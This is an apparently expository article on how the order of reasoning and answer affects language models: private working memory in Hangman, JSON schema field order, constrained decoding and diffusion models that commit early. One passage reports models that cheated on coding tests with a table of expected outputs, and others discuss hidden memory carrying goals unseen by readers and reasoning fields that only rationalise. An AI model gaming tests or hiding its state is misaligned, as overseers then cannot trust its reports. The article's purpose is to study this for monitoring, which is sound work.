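In Hangman, a host that sees only the conversation draws its reply y from π(y | H, x), which depends on the conversation H and the player's guess x but not on the secret word s. Suppose the board shows six blanks and the player asks about the letter A. The host must say yes with probability 1 if the secret is "galaxy" and with probability 0 if it is "jungle". The conversation and the guess are identical in both cases, so the model's probability of saying yes is also identical, and it can't be both 1 and 0. Answering at random doesn't solve this. Writing the word in the conversation would, but the player would see it.

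The proof assumes that the same conversation could fit more than one secret. A model that chose "planet" in every game could stay consistent without any memory, by arriving at the same word each turn. GPT-OSS 120B did choose "planet" very often, but not reliably enough to stay consistent. The result also doesn't apply if the interface carries the model's reasoning forward between turns, as some now can.

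### Private working memory

To measure consistency, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into six branches. In one, the player asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of the other five, the player asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the board, and one of these five words was the revealed one. A run counted as consistent only if the model said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and hadn't already given the secret away. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model and method.

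Their remedy is a private working memory, a block of text that the program inserts into the prompt each turn but never shows to the user. It has sections for goals and plans, for facts, and for current notes. In one version the model decides when to edit the memory. In the other, which they call a workflow, the program makes a separate call after every reply to update it. That call sees the conversation, the reply and the reasoning behind the reply, so it can save the secret before the program discards the reasoning. These are the shares of consistent hangman games when each update rewrote the whole memory:

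| Method | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All past reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private memory, model decides | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private memory, updated every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of enforcement. Qwen3-32B could use a private memory well, but rarely did so reliably until the program required it to update the memory. Christian and Mazor's models similarly usually left their self-call tool unused.

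Four existing memory systems scored between 0% and 14% on hangman, no better than the plain conversation. They store and retrieve what was said, such as the letters the player has guessed, but nobody said the secret word. Keeping all the reasoning works but takes roughly ten times as much text as the private memory, which usually stayed under 100 tokens.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested a medical exercise, in which the model holds a hidden diagnosis and a trainee asks about symptoms. A trainee who practises with an inconsistent patient may learn the wrong lesson without noticing. Updating the memory every turn raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 96% and Qwen3-235B's from 14% to 56%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 12% to 18%. Without a private memory, Qwen3-32B often gave the diagnosis away, which they attribute to training that favours openness.

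The score measures whether the model sticks to one secret when it is questioned, but not whether that secret fits the earlier replies. A host that switched from "galaxy" to "jungle" on the second turn and then kept to "jungle" could still count as consistent.

### What an overseer can check

When the program deletes the question, an overseer has everything the answering stage received. If the frog chain reaches 108 and the final answer is 118, the error arose in the answering stage. If the chain contains a mistake, the overseer can correct it and run the answering stage again. A correct answer doesn't show that the steps are valid, though. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on reasoning swapped between unrelated school maths problems. The models still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training, without ever writing a valid derivation.

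A chain that only states a settled answer can still be useful to a monitor. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) weakened the direct route from prompt to answer during training, but let the model use the whole context afterwards. In one experiment, models learned to repair faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They often cheated by using a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never showed this. Three of the four methods tested made the table appear in the reasoning much more often. The models still cheated, and all versions passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. The researchers counted any reasoning that contained code for the table, so some models may just have drafted their answers there, but a monitor could have caught the cheating either way.

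By default, private working memory instead hides the model's state from anyone who reads only the conversation. In a game of Hangman, that reader sees the host's plausible replies but can't tell whether they are based on an actual secret word. The memory can also carry goals and plans from one turn to the next without any reply revealing them. The operator can make this state visible by logging the memory, which is short and in plain language. Baldelli and colleagues published an example that gives the secret word as "planet", lists the guesses D, A and T, and records five remaining lives.

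The log has to include every version of the memory. When an update replaces the whole memory, the final text shows only the last secret, so it wouldn't reveal that a hangman host had switched words. With the full log, a program can check each reply against the word recorded at the time. The check matters because the call that writes the reply receives both the memory and the conversation, and nothing forces it to follow the memory. For hangman, ordinary code could store the word and answer the guesses, but a simulated patient has to answer questions that no fixed rule covers.

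Users could have some assurance that the secret word stays the same without seeing it during the game. When challenged, Gemini 3 proposed printing a hash, a code computed from the word, at the start, so that the player could recompute it at the end and compare the two. The surrounding program would have to store the word and compute the hash. It should also add random text to the word before hashing, because otherwise a player could find the word by hashing every word in the dictionary.

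Logging works here because the hidden state is text. The looped models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token, so their intermediate state is a series of activations. A log of the models' text would not contain these activations, and the researchers write that they can't manipulate them the way others edit a chain of thought.

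## Schemas that put the reasoning field before the answer field

Separate calls and private notes take extra time and tokens. A developer can use less of both by fixing the format of the reply so that the model writes its reasoning before its answer within one call. Many programs need a fixed format anyway, usually JSON, which stores data as named fields. The developer supplies a schema that lists the fields and the kind of value each one can hold. If the reasoning field comes before the answer field, the model has to finish writing its reasoning before it can start the answer.

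### How a schema controls each token

Constrained decoding enforces the schema by blocking disallowed tokens while the model writes. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the software works out, before each token, which tokens the schema still allows.

Suppose the schema has a text field called "reasoning", followed by a whole-number field called "answer". The software first allows only an opening brace, then only the tokens that spell the key "reasoning", even if the model would otherwise have opened with "The answer is". The model can write almost anything in the reasoning field, including the answer, or leave it empty. Once the model closes the field's quotation marks, the software allows only the key "answer", then digits, then the closing brace.

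Blocking tokens removes some of the probability, so the software scales up the rest. If p(s) is the model's probability for an allowed token s, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, the new probability is

p′(s) = p(s) / Z

Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and the answer is a single token. The model gives the correct number a probability of 0.60, wrong numbers a total of 0.15, and text the program couldn't parse the remaining 0.25. The schema rules out the unparseable text, so Z = 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, and the correct number's probability rises to 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

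For a longer answer, the software does this division at every step. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that if the correct answer Y* fits the schema, then

P′(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) ≥ P(Y* | x, R)

Here x is the prompt, R is the reasoning, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. Each Z is at most 1, so enforcing the format can't make the correct answer less likely. If the format blocks any token that the model might otherwise have written at some point in that answer, enforcing it makes the correct answer more likely.

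The theorem holds the reasoning fixed, so it does not cover how a schema affects the reasoning itself. Making a model reason inside a JSON field can change the reasoning it writes, and therefore its overall accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues treat constraints on the reasoning separately and conclude that they can help or hurt.

Under the theorem, an answer also counts as correct only if it is in the right format. Suppose that, in the example above, 0.20 of the 0.25 was the correct number followed by a stray unit. A person reading the replies would already have marked 80% of them right, so enforcement only made them easier to parse. Enforcement can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that is about to write "89,000" where the format forbids commas. With the comma blocked, it may write "890000" instead. The theorem still holds, because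 the probability of writing exactly "89000" hasn't fallen, but a reader would have accepted "89,000".

### Three measurements of the cost

The dispute about formats began in 2024. According to Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Tam and colleagues found that strict formats lowered performance on reasoning tasks by 10–30%. Geng and colleagues report that Will Kurt of the company dottxt replied that the losses came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. They reran three of the tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with a schema that put the reasoning first. None of the four enforcement tools they tried lowered the score on any task, and the best one raised scores by three to four points.

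In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave models maths, science and logic questions and compared free text with replies in JSON and three other formats. In six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy fell even though the formats put the reasoning before the answer. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or no accuracy from the request.

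The formatted replies were usually shorter than the free-form ones, by a median of 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the reply's length changed most, whether it grew or shrank. This suggests that asking for a format changed how much reasoning the models wrote out.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, came to the opposite conclusion about the cause. These are the scores of three models on 200 GSM8K problems, with reasoning mode off:

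| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models, and enforcing it lowered the scores of all three, though Verma describes the enforced score for gpt-oss-20b as noisier than the others.

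Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing the required format usually helped. They tested ten open models, using an eleventh to extract answers in some runs, and kept the prompt and format the same with and without enforcement. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0% without enforcement to 86.7% with it.

### Why they disagree

All three studies included Qwen3-8B, which makes the differences easier to trace:

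| Study and test | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, MATH-500 | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| Verma, GSM8K | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GSM8K | 88.8% | 56.7% | 90.9% |

(In the last row, a second call extracted the answer from the free text.)

The 56.7% is mostly a result of how Nguyen's team scored the replies. They counted every reply that their program couldn't parse as wrong, even if it was valid JSON wrapped in formatting marks. The program could parse only 62.6% of the replies, and about 91% of those were right (56.7/62.6), which is close to the rate for the enforced replies. Gemma rose from zero for the same reason, since the program could parse only 0.2% of its unenforced replies. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted replies and used a language model to judge the maths answers. Their figures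 therefore better reflect how a format affects reasoning, while Nguyen's gains come largely from replies that a program can now parse.

The tests differed too. GSM8K problems need only a few lines of working, which fit easily into a JSON field. MATH-500 problems need more, so a model that cuts its working short can lose more accuracy.

Verma calls the accuracy loss from enforcement a "per-model lottery", but Llama-3.1-8B's 25.3-point loss seems to depend on more than the model. In Geng's experiment, the same model scored 80.1% on GSM8K without enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it. Verma doesn't specify which fields the enforced format contained. Qwen3-8B could hardly have reached 93.9% without writing out some working, so the format must have left room for it, but Llama may have used that room differently.

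The theorem protects only one exact spelling of the correct answer, so enforcing a format can still lower accuracy. This may explain a result from a much smaller model that appears to contradict the theorem. In Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B turned meeting requests into calendar entries. When JSON was requested but not enforced, all of its entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. When the same format was enforced, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Blocking tokens has no effect on a model that wasn't going to write them, so either enforcement changed something that the validity check ignored, such as the spacing or the order of the fields, or the two setups differed in some other way.

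Some studies find hardly any effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis in which the output format made no difference in 43 of 48 scenarios. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four models that take customers' orders. Enforcing the schema instead of just requesting it changed the share of correct orders by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points. Only the smallest model's change, from 0% to 2%, was statistically significant.

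### Reasoning inside the format and before it

Nguyen and colleagues also compared two formats that both put the reasoning first. In one, the model reasons inside a JSON field. In the other, it reasons in free text, and enforcement begins only when it is ready to write the answer as JSON. The task was to join the last letters of four names:

| Model | Reasoning inside the JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
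|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

The software enforced the answer's format in both columns, so that enforcement can't explain the differences. The weaker models did much worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned before it. The stronger models did about equally well either way.

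Lee and colleagues got a similar benefit by splitting the work between two model calls. The first call produces a free-text answer from a prompt that doesn't mention a format, and the second converts that answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in two.

A strict answer format can also make the answer match the reasoning. In one of Nguyen's examples, a model correctly listed the last letters of four names as a, a, d and y, but then answered "aaday". When the schema required exactly four letters, it answered "aady". Such rules, which exclude impossible answers, raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

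### What the fields ask for

Adding a reasoning field can improve accuracy substantially when the schema otherwise has no place for reasoning. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) had models sort items into categories with invented names, using a schema with a single field for the label. Requiring a reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points wherever there was room for improvement.

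A reasoning field can also prevent a model from committing to answers too soon. On logic puzzles, Lee and colleagues found that Nvidia's nemotron3-nano tended to begin its free-text replies by filling in a table before working through the clues, and early mistakes in the table led to more. The JSON format made it reason step by step first, and its accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points from 43%. Another model, olmo3.1-32b, guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-text replies to these puzzles, which the required field prevented.

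The name of the field matters as well, because the model reads it before writing the field's contents. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed a reasoning field's name from "steps" to a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the format enforced throughout:

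| Model | "steps" | Sentence in the enforced schema only | Sentence in the schema and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.8% |

In the middle column, the prompt still described the field as "steps", so the model read one name and had to write another. That mismatch may explain why both Llama models did worse, since they improved when the two names matched. Qwen2.5-7B improved either way. (The scores for Llama-3.1-8B are another sign that the 55.2% in Verma's test depended on the setup.)

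The schema can also dictate how the reasoning begins. Nguyen and colleagues required it to open with "Let's think step by step", which generally raised accuracy but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a maths competition by 6.6 points.

### Prompts that ask for the conclusion first

When no schema enforces the intended order, other instructions in the prompt can undo it. Jo again asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash, this time using Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a ten-line prompt telling it to go through the situation, task, action and result, the model correctly recommended driving in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a follow-up.

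Jo then put the same four steps into the prompt of a working product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions, including "Lead with specifics". The model got the question right in none of 20 trials with one user profile, and in 6 of 20 with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be at the car wash.

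That reply shows how a model can keep an early conclusion despite reasoning that contradicts it. The success rates are weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the long prompt differed from the short one in dozens of other ways. Jo could test the explanation by removing only the lines that encourage a quick conclusion. A schema with the recommendation in its last field would have prevented the model from giving "Walk" as a separate answer before the reasoning, but the model could still have written it at the start of the reasoning.

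### When answering first does as well or better

Writing the answer first doesn't always lower accuracy. For the image task described earlier, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* reports that answering first also cut a 3-billion-parameter model's error rate from 14.2% to 8.2%, below the 9.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned first. In another model family, 3.2% of the replies that began with reasoning ran out of space before reaching an answer.

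Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, found a smaller advantage on yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. They told four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters to state a conclusion, support it with evidence, and then repeat it. Average accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 78.6% for ordinary chain of thought and 80.9% for a bare answer.

Some of the advantage may come from scoring. Without the instructions about stating the answer clearly, average accuracy fell to 51.0%. On one set of financial questions it fell to 35.1%, although the models got 94.3% of the same questions right when they gave only the answer. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the grading program probably failed to find some of the answers.

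Qian and colleagues argue mainly from the needs of readers. Lawyers and military officers learn to put the conclusion first so that a reader knows what each piece of evidence has to support. How someone reached a conclusion differs from how they defend it, and a reviewer may care more about the defence. The researchers also warn that a well-organized justification can make a wrong answer more convincing.

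A schema can have the model write its reasoning first, so that the reasoning is available when it writes the answer. After parsing the fields, a program can still display the answer above the reasoning for the reader.

### Requested and forced answers

Models often reason even when the prompt tells them not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

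When asked for just the answer, 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and about two-thirds of those long answers contained a step of reasoning. A third of the answers were still long when the models were told not to show any working "under any circumstances". In one example, a model asked for just the answer wrote 84 tokens, explaining how to divide by a fraction and correctly giving 3/2. The same model's forced answer was "10 × 3/2", which was wrong.

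This affects how much reasoning appears to help. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, answered 398 maths questions with its reasoning mode switched off. Telling it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over its requested answers, but by 16.0 points over its forced ones. It had written a long answer to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone, so it had already gained most of the benefit. If long requested answers are as good as step-by-step ones, and short ones are as good as forced ones, the measured gain should be about

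16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points

which is close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues found. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. A small measured gain from chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't need to reason in text.

A prompt can request an answer alone, but enforcing a schema with only an answer field comes close to forcing the model to give one. Ray tested this enforcement on three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. It raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The largest drop was in arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%. Only a third of the arithmetic outputs had been valid without enforcement, so the models may have been writing some of their working where the schema didn't allow it. A developer who enforces an answer-only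 schema to tidy up the output can unknowingly remove reasoning the model relied on.

### Models that reason before the first field

Field order matters much less for a reasoning model, which writes its chain of thought before the JSON. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the format applied only to the visible reply. Fewer than 3% of the sentences in the hidden reasoning mentioned anything related to format, and the amount of reasoning depended mainly on the question. The formats lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 5 to 11 points, depending on the task, when reasoning mode was off, but raised it by one or two points when it was on.

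A model that produces hidden reasoning before the JSON may have written thousands of tokens and stated its answer several times before it starts the first field. Putting the answer field first therefore does little harm. Putting the reasoning field first gives little assurance that the model reasons before it decides, because it can fill that field with a summary or an argument for the answer it has already reached. The schema controls the order of the fields, but not the hidden reasoning that may have produced the answer.

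(All of this assumes a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion models, which Yu and colleagues also studied, can settle a later field before an earlier one.)

### What a filled field tells an overseer

A schema can require a reasoning field before the answer, but it can't guarantee that the field contains reasoning or that the answer depends on it. When Lee and colleagues made gpt-5.4-nano follow an XML format, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It often skipped the calculation and wrote placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", where the answer should have been, and these replies could still be valid XML. The older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and format.

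The field can also be accurate but uninformative. In one of Nguyen's unenforced runs, a model worked through eight names in ordinary text, then added a JSON object whose "reason" field said only that the last letter of each word is extracted and joined to the others. A program that saved just the JSON would have kept this general description and discarded the working, where an overseer could have looked for the mistake.

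Enforcement can hide another warning sign, the malformed reply, which a program can detect and then reject or try again. In Ray's tests of small models, the answer-only schema eliminated malformed replies, while the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Verma found a similar gap between validity and correctness in tool calls. A schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema didn't raise their share of correct calls.

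*When JSON Is Not Enough* therefore recommends that a program never carry out a transaction just because the output fits the schema. A separate check should compare the order in the output with the facts, such as what is on the menu, and the program should log both the output and the result of the check.

Fixed fields make it easier to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Because the reasoning has its own field, a program can empty that field or insert a mistake, as Lanham and colleagues did with free text, and then have the model write the answer field again. If the answer rarely changes, an overseer shouldn't treat the reasoning field as an account of how the model reached the answer. For a reasoning model, the test also has to remove or alter the hidden reasoning, because otherwise the model can take the answer from there.

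## Diffusion models, where written order is not decision order

A schema that puts the reasoning field first works because most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model can settle the last word of a reply while most of the earlier text is still blank. Developers are interested in these models mainly for their speed. Google's DiffusionGemma, an open model with 26 billion parameters, generates text up to four times faster on graphics processors, according to O'Donoghue and Flennerhag's *DiffusionGemma* (2026).

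### Filling in the blanks

In masked diffusion, the software starts with a fixed number of blank positions, called the canvas. On each pass, the model reads the question and the whole canvas and predicts a token for every blank at once. Its confidence at position j is the probability of its top choice there:

c(j) = the largest p(v | question, canvas) over all tokens v

The software keeps the most confident predictions, blanks out the rest, and runs the model again. In most of the systems below, a kept token is permanent, and later passes treat it as part of the context.

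Suppose pens cost $3 each, and Ana buys four with a $2 coupon. The model has eight positions to state what she pays, and the software keeps two tokens per pass. An invented run might go like this:

| Pass | Canvas afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ Answer : ▢ |
| 2 | ▢ ▢ ▢ = ▢ Answer : 12 |
| 3 | 4 ▢ 3 = ▢ Answer : 12 |
| 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 Answer : 12 |

The model commits to 12 on the second pass, and the last two passes fill in working that leads to it. A reader of the finished text would think the calculation came first. If the software had kept the last position blank until the end, the model might have written "12 − 2 = 10", which fits in the same space.

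Yeom, Sok and colleagues point out in *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) that every pass runs the full network on the whole question, so even an early answer may reflect several passes of computation and isn't necessarily a guess.

### When the answer has to come first on the page

A model that fills in blanks in any order could, in principle, work out its answer last even when the answer comes first in the text. Yu and colleagues tested this with ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems in which the model must find three or four numbers in a long passage and use them in a formula. Requiring the answer before the reasoning lowered the accuracy of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B from 91.8% to 29.4%, but lowered that of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, only from 69.0% to 57.3%. LLaDA was therefore more accurate only when the answer had to come first. Dream-7B, a diffusion model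 initialized from an autoregressive model's weights, lost about 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K when the answer came first, so how a diffusion model is trained also matters.

Yu and colleagues propose that confidence produces a sensible order automatically. The model is less confident about hard answers, so the software leaves them until later. These are LLaDA's results with the answer printed first, on a canvas that took 256 passes to fill:

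| Formula | Pass at which the answer was complete | The same, filling from left to right | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 | 99% |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 | 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 | 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 | 1% |

(The accuracy figures are for the confidence-based order.)

This breaks down with the second formula, where finding the numbers and combining them are about equally hard, so confidence doesn't separate the two steps and the model commits to an answer too soon. The model can't solve the fourth formula however late it commits to an answer. A longer canvas also weakens the effect. With 64 positions, the model's predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 passes, but with 256 positions, this took 49 to 87 passes for the first three formulas.

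LLaDA's advantage comes only partly from waiting until it is confident. When the software made LLaDA fill in the canvas from left to right, with the answer printed first, the model had to commit to its answer before the reasoning. It still lost only 26% of its accuracy, compared with Qwen's 68%. When it filled the blanks in random order, it lost 15%, slightly less than the 17% it lost with the confidence-based order.

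Confidence can also favour the wrong order. In 2,447 + 1,553, the first digit looks like 3, but a carry from the last column passes through every column and makes it 4. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) tested a version of LLaDA-8B on 200 sums with carries that ran through 28 columns. The model got 8.5% wrong when it filled in its most confident digits first and none wrong when it worked from right to left. In some of the errors, it committed to a digit, like the 3 above, while the columns that digit depended on were still blank. On Sudoku, though, small models did better with a confidence-based order than with the solver-based orders that Kim and No tried.

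*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) found that the confidence-based order tends to skip words such as "Therefore" and "Since". The model fills them in later to connect text that is already there, which is very small-scale post-hoc reasoning. With 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming test, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing left to right, and 0.6% only when choosing its own order. With a single attempt, the free order was often as good or better.

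### Fact-checking, where a delay lowers accuracy

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, asked three models to judge 500 real-world claims as true or false and to justify each verdict. The prompt supplied the evidence, and the reply was a short JSON object with the two fields in either order:

| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
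| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |

Each result comes from a single run, so differences of one to three points may be due to chance. Qwen3-8B also ran with its thinking mode on, so it could reason before writing either field. LLaDA settled its verdict within the first few passes, whichever field came first.

Devasier then blocked LLaDA's verdict until the model had filled in a set share of the canvas:

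| Share filled in before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter made no difference, probably because it was mostly JSON punctuation and field names. After that, the model often predicted the right verdict early and then switched as the justification grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift.

Two further tests suggest how this happens. In one, Devasier fixed a wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write the justification. 44% of the justifications contradicted the verdict and supported the right one, while the other 56% defended the wrong verdict with bad logic, invented facts or other errors. For example, one true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. With the verdict fixed as false, the model wrote that she was confirmed on September 26.

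Devasier then gave LLaDA these justifications and let it choose the verdict. It was 57.3% accurate, compared with 97.1% when given justifications written by people. The verdict clearly depends on the text, but the gap probably overstates how much, because a good human justification nearly reveals the verdict. Devasier also removed words such as "supported" and "correctly" from the model's justifications, which made arguments for true claims especially hard to recognize, and accuracy on those claims was only 17.2%.

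### Arithmetic, where a delay raises accuracy

Yeom and colleagues call a reply answer-first if the model commits to the answer before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. They compared LLaDA-8B's free order with a gate that lets it commit only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, accuracy was:

| Instruction | Free order | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| End with the answer | 76.9% | 82.5% |
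| Think step by step, then end with the answer | 74.3% | 83.2% |

With the free order, telling the model to think step by step raised the share of answer-first replies from 15.9% to 24.5% and slightly lowered accuracy. With the simpler instruction, the gate corrected 59.5% of the wrong answer-first replies but only 16.4% of the other wrong replies. This suggests that early commitment caused some of the errors, although answer-first errors might be easier to correct for other reasons.

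On the harder MATH-500 problems, the benefit depended on the model and the size of the canvas:

| Model | Canvas | Reasoning committed after the answer, free order | Gain from the gate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 80% | +9.3 |
| | 512 | 77% | +8.1 |
| | 1,024 | 2% | +0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 256 | 84% | +13.0 |
| | 512 | 80% | +6.9 |
| | 1,024 | 6% | +4.9 |
| Dream-7B | 256 | 2% | +3.2 |
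| | 512 | 2% | +2.4 |
| | 1,024 | 1% | +5.3 |

On a short canvas, the LLaDA models filled most of the space with reasoning that came too late to affect the answer. On a long canvas, they rarely did this, and the gate helped less. Dream doesn't fit this explanation. Its largest gain came mostly from 54 replies that filled the whole canvas and were all wrong. Excluding those replies, the gain is one point.

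The gate changes the order of the entire reply, so Yeom and colleagues also tested the answer's timing separately. They made 640 GSM8K questions multiple-choice and gave the model a canvas with 280 blanks for reasoning and one for the answer letter. In one condition, they blocked the answer blank until pass 140, about halfway through. As a control, they blocked a reasoning blank that the model would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer.

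| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying other tokens by the same amount. Those other tokens were not matched to the answer in importance, so delaying a key intermediate result might also help.

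### The layout can cause the early answer

Yeom and colleagues caution that their test layout, which reserves a blank for the answer, seems to make models answer earlier. With the blank, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B committed to an answer 2% and 0.7% of the way through. Without it, on MATH-500, they committed 23% and 42% of the way through. The questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

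*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence. Among the GSM8K problems that LLaDA-8B eventually solved, the right answer had appeared as the model's top prediction by a quarter of the way through decoding in 7.9% of cases. Adding the word "Answer:" to mark where the answer belongs raised this to 59.7%. The delay in Yeom's multiple-choice test may therefore partly repair a problem that the reserved blank created.

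A JSON schema with an answer field similarly marks where the answer goes. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured how closely DiffusionGemma's order of commitment follows the order on the page, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. The score was between 0.43 and 0.60 for maths, code, facts and prose, but −0.04 for JSON. Putting the reasoning field first therefore gives little assurance that such a model will fill it first.

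### Why the same delay helps and harms

Without a delay, LLaDA-8B scored 86.2% on the fact-checking test and 86.7% on the multiple-choice arithmetic test. Holding back the answer until about halfway through generation lowered the fact-checking score by 7.0 points and raised the arithmetic score by 3.3.

The most likely reason is what the model writes before it settles on an answer. In arithmetic, that text can contain intermediate results that the answer needs. In the fact-checking test, the evidence was already in the prompt, so a short justification could add little except mistakes. The answer depends on the text in both cases, and delaying the answer helps only if the text is better than the model's first judgment.

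But the two tests differ in other ways. Devasier's canvas had 64 positions, which left about 48 tokens for justification, compared with 280 for reasoning in the arithmetic test. Devasier also didn't delay any other token for comparison, so part of the loss might come from disrupting the usual order. Lack of space alone seems a weaker explanation, because the gate helped the LLaDA models most on short MATH canvases, although even those had 256 positions. Running both tasks with the same canvas and control would help settle this.

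A program can also discourage early answers without blocking them. Kim, Kang and Choi (2026), in *Thinking Diffusion*, lower the confidence score C of positions near the end of the canvas, most strongly in the early passes:

C′ = C · [1 − γ(1 − t) · r]

Here r is the position's place in the canvas, from 0 to 1, t is the share of passes completed, and γ sets the strength. On V*Bench, a set of 191 questions about details in images, this raised the accuracy of the diffusion model LaViDa from 43.4% to 45.5%.

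Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, tested a stricter order with the same model and benchmark, making the model finish each block of eight positions before starting the next. Accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.8%, because 8.4% of the replies no longer contained a usable answer. Both changes amount to about four questions, so neither is strong evidence. Deciding later isn't reliably better in Yeom's tests either. Narrowing the gate from 128 positions to one made no clear difference to accuracy on MATH-500, and the standard gate didn't measurably improve results on two programming tests.

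### A record of what the model committed to first

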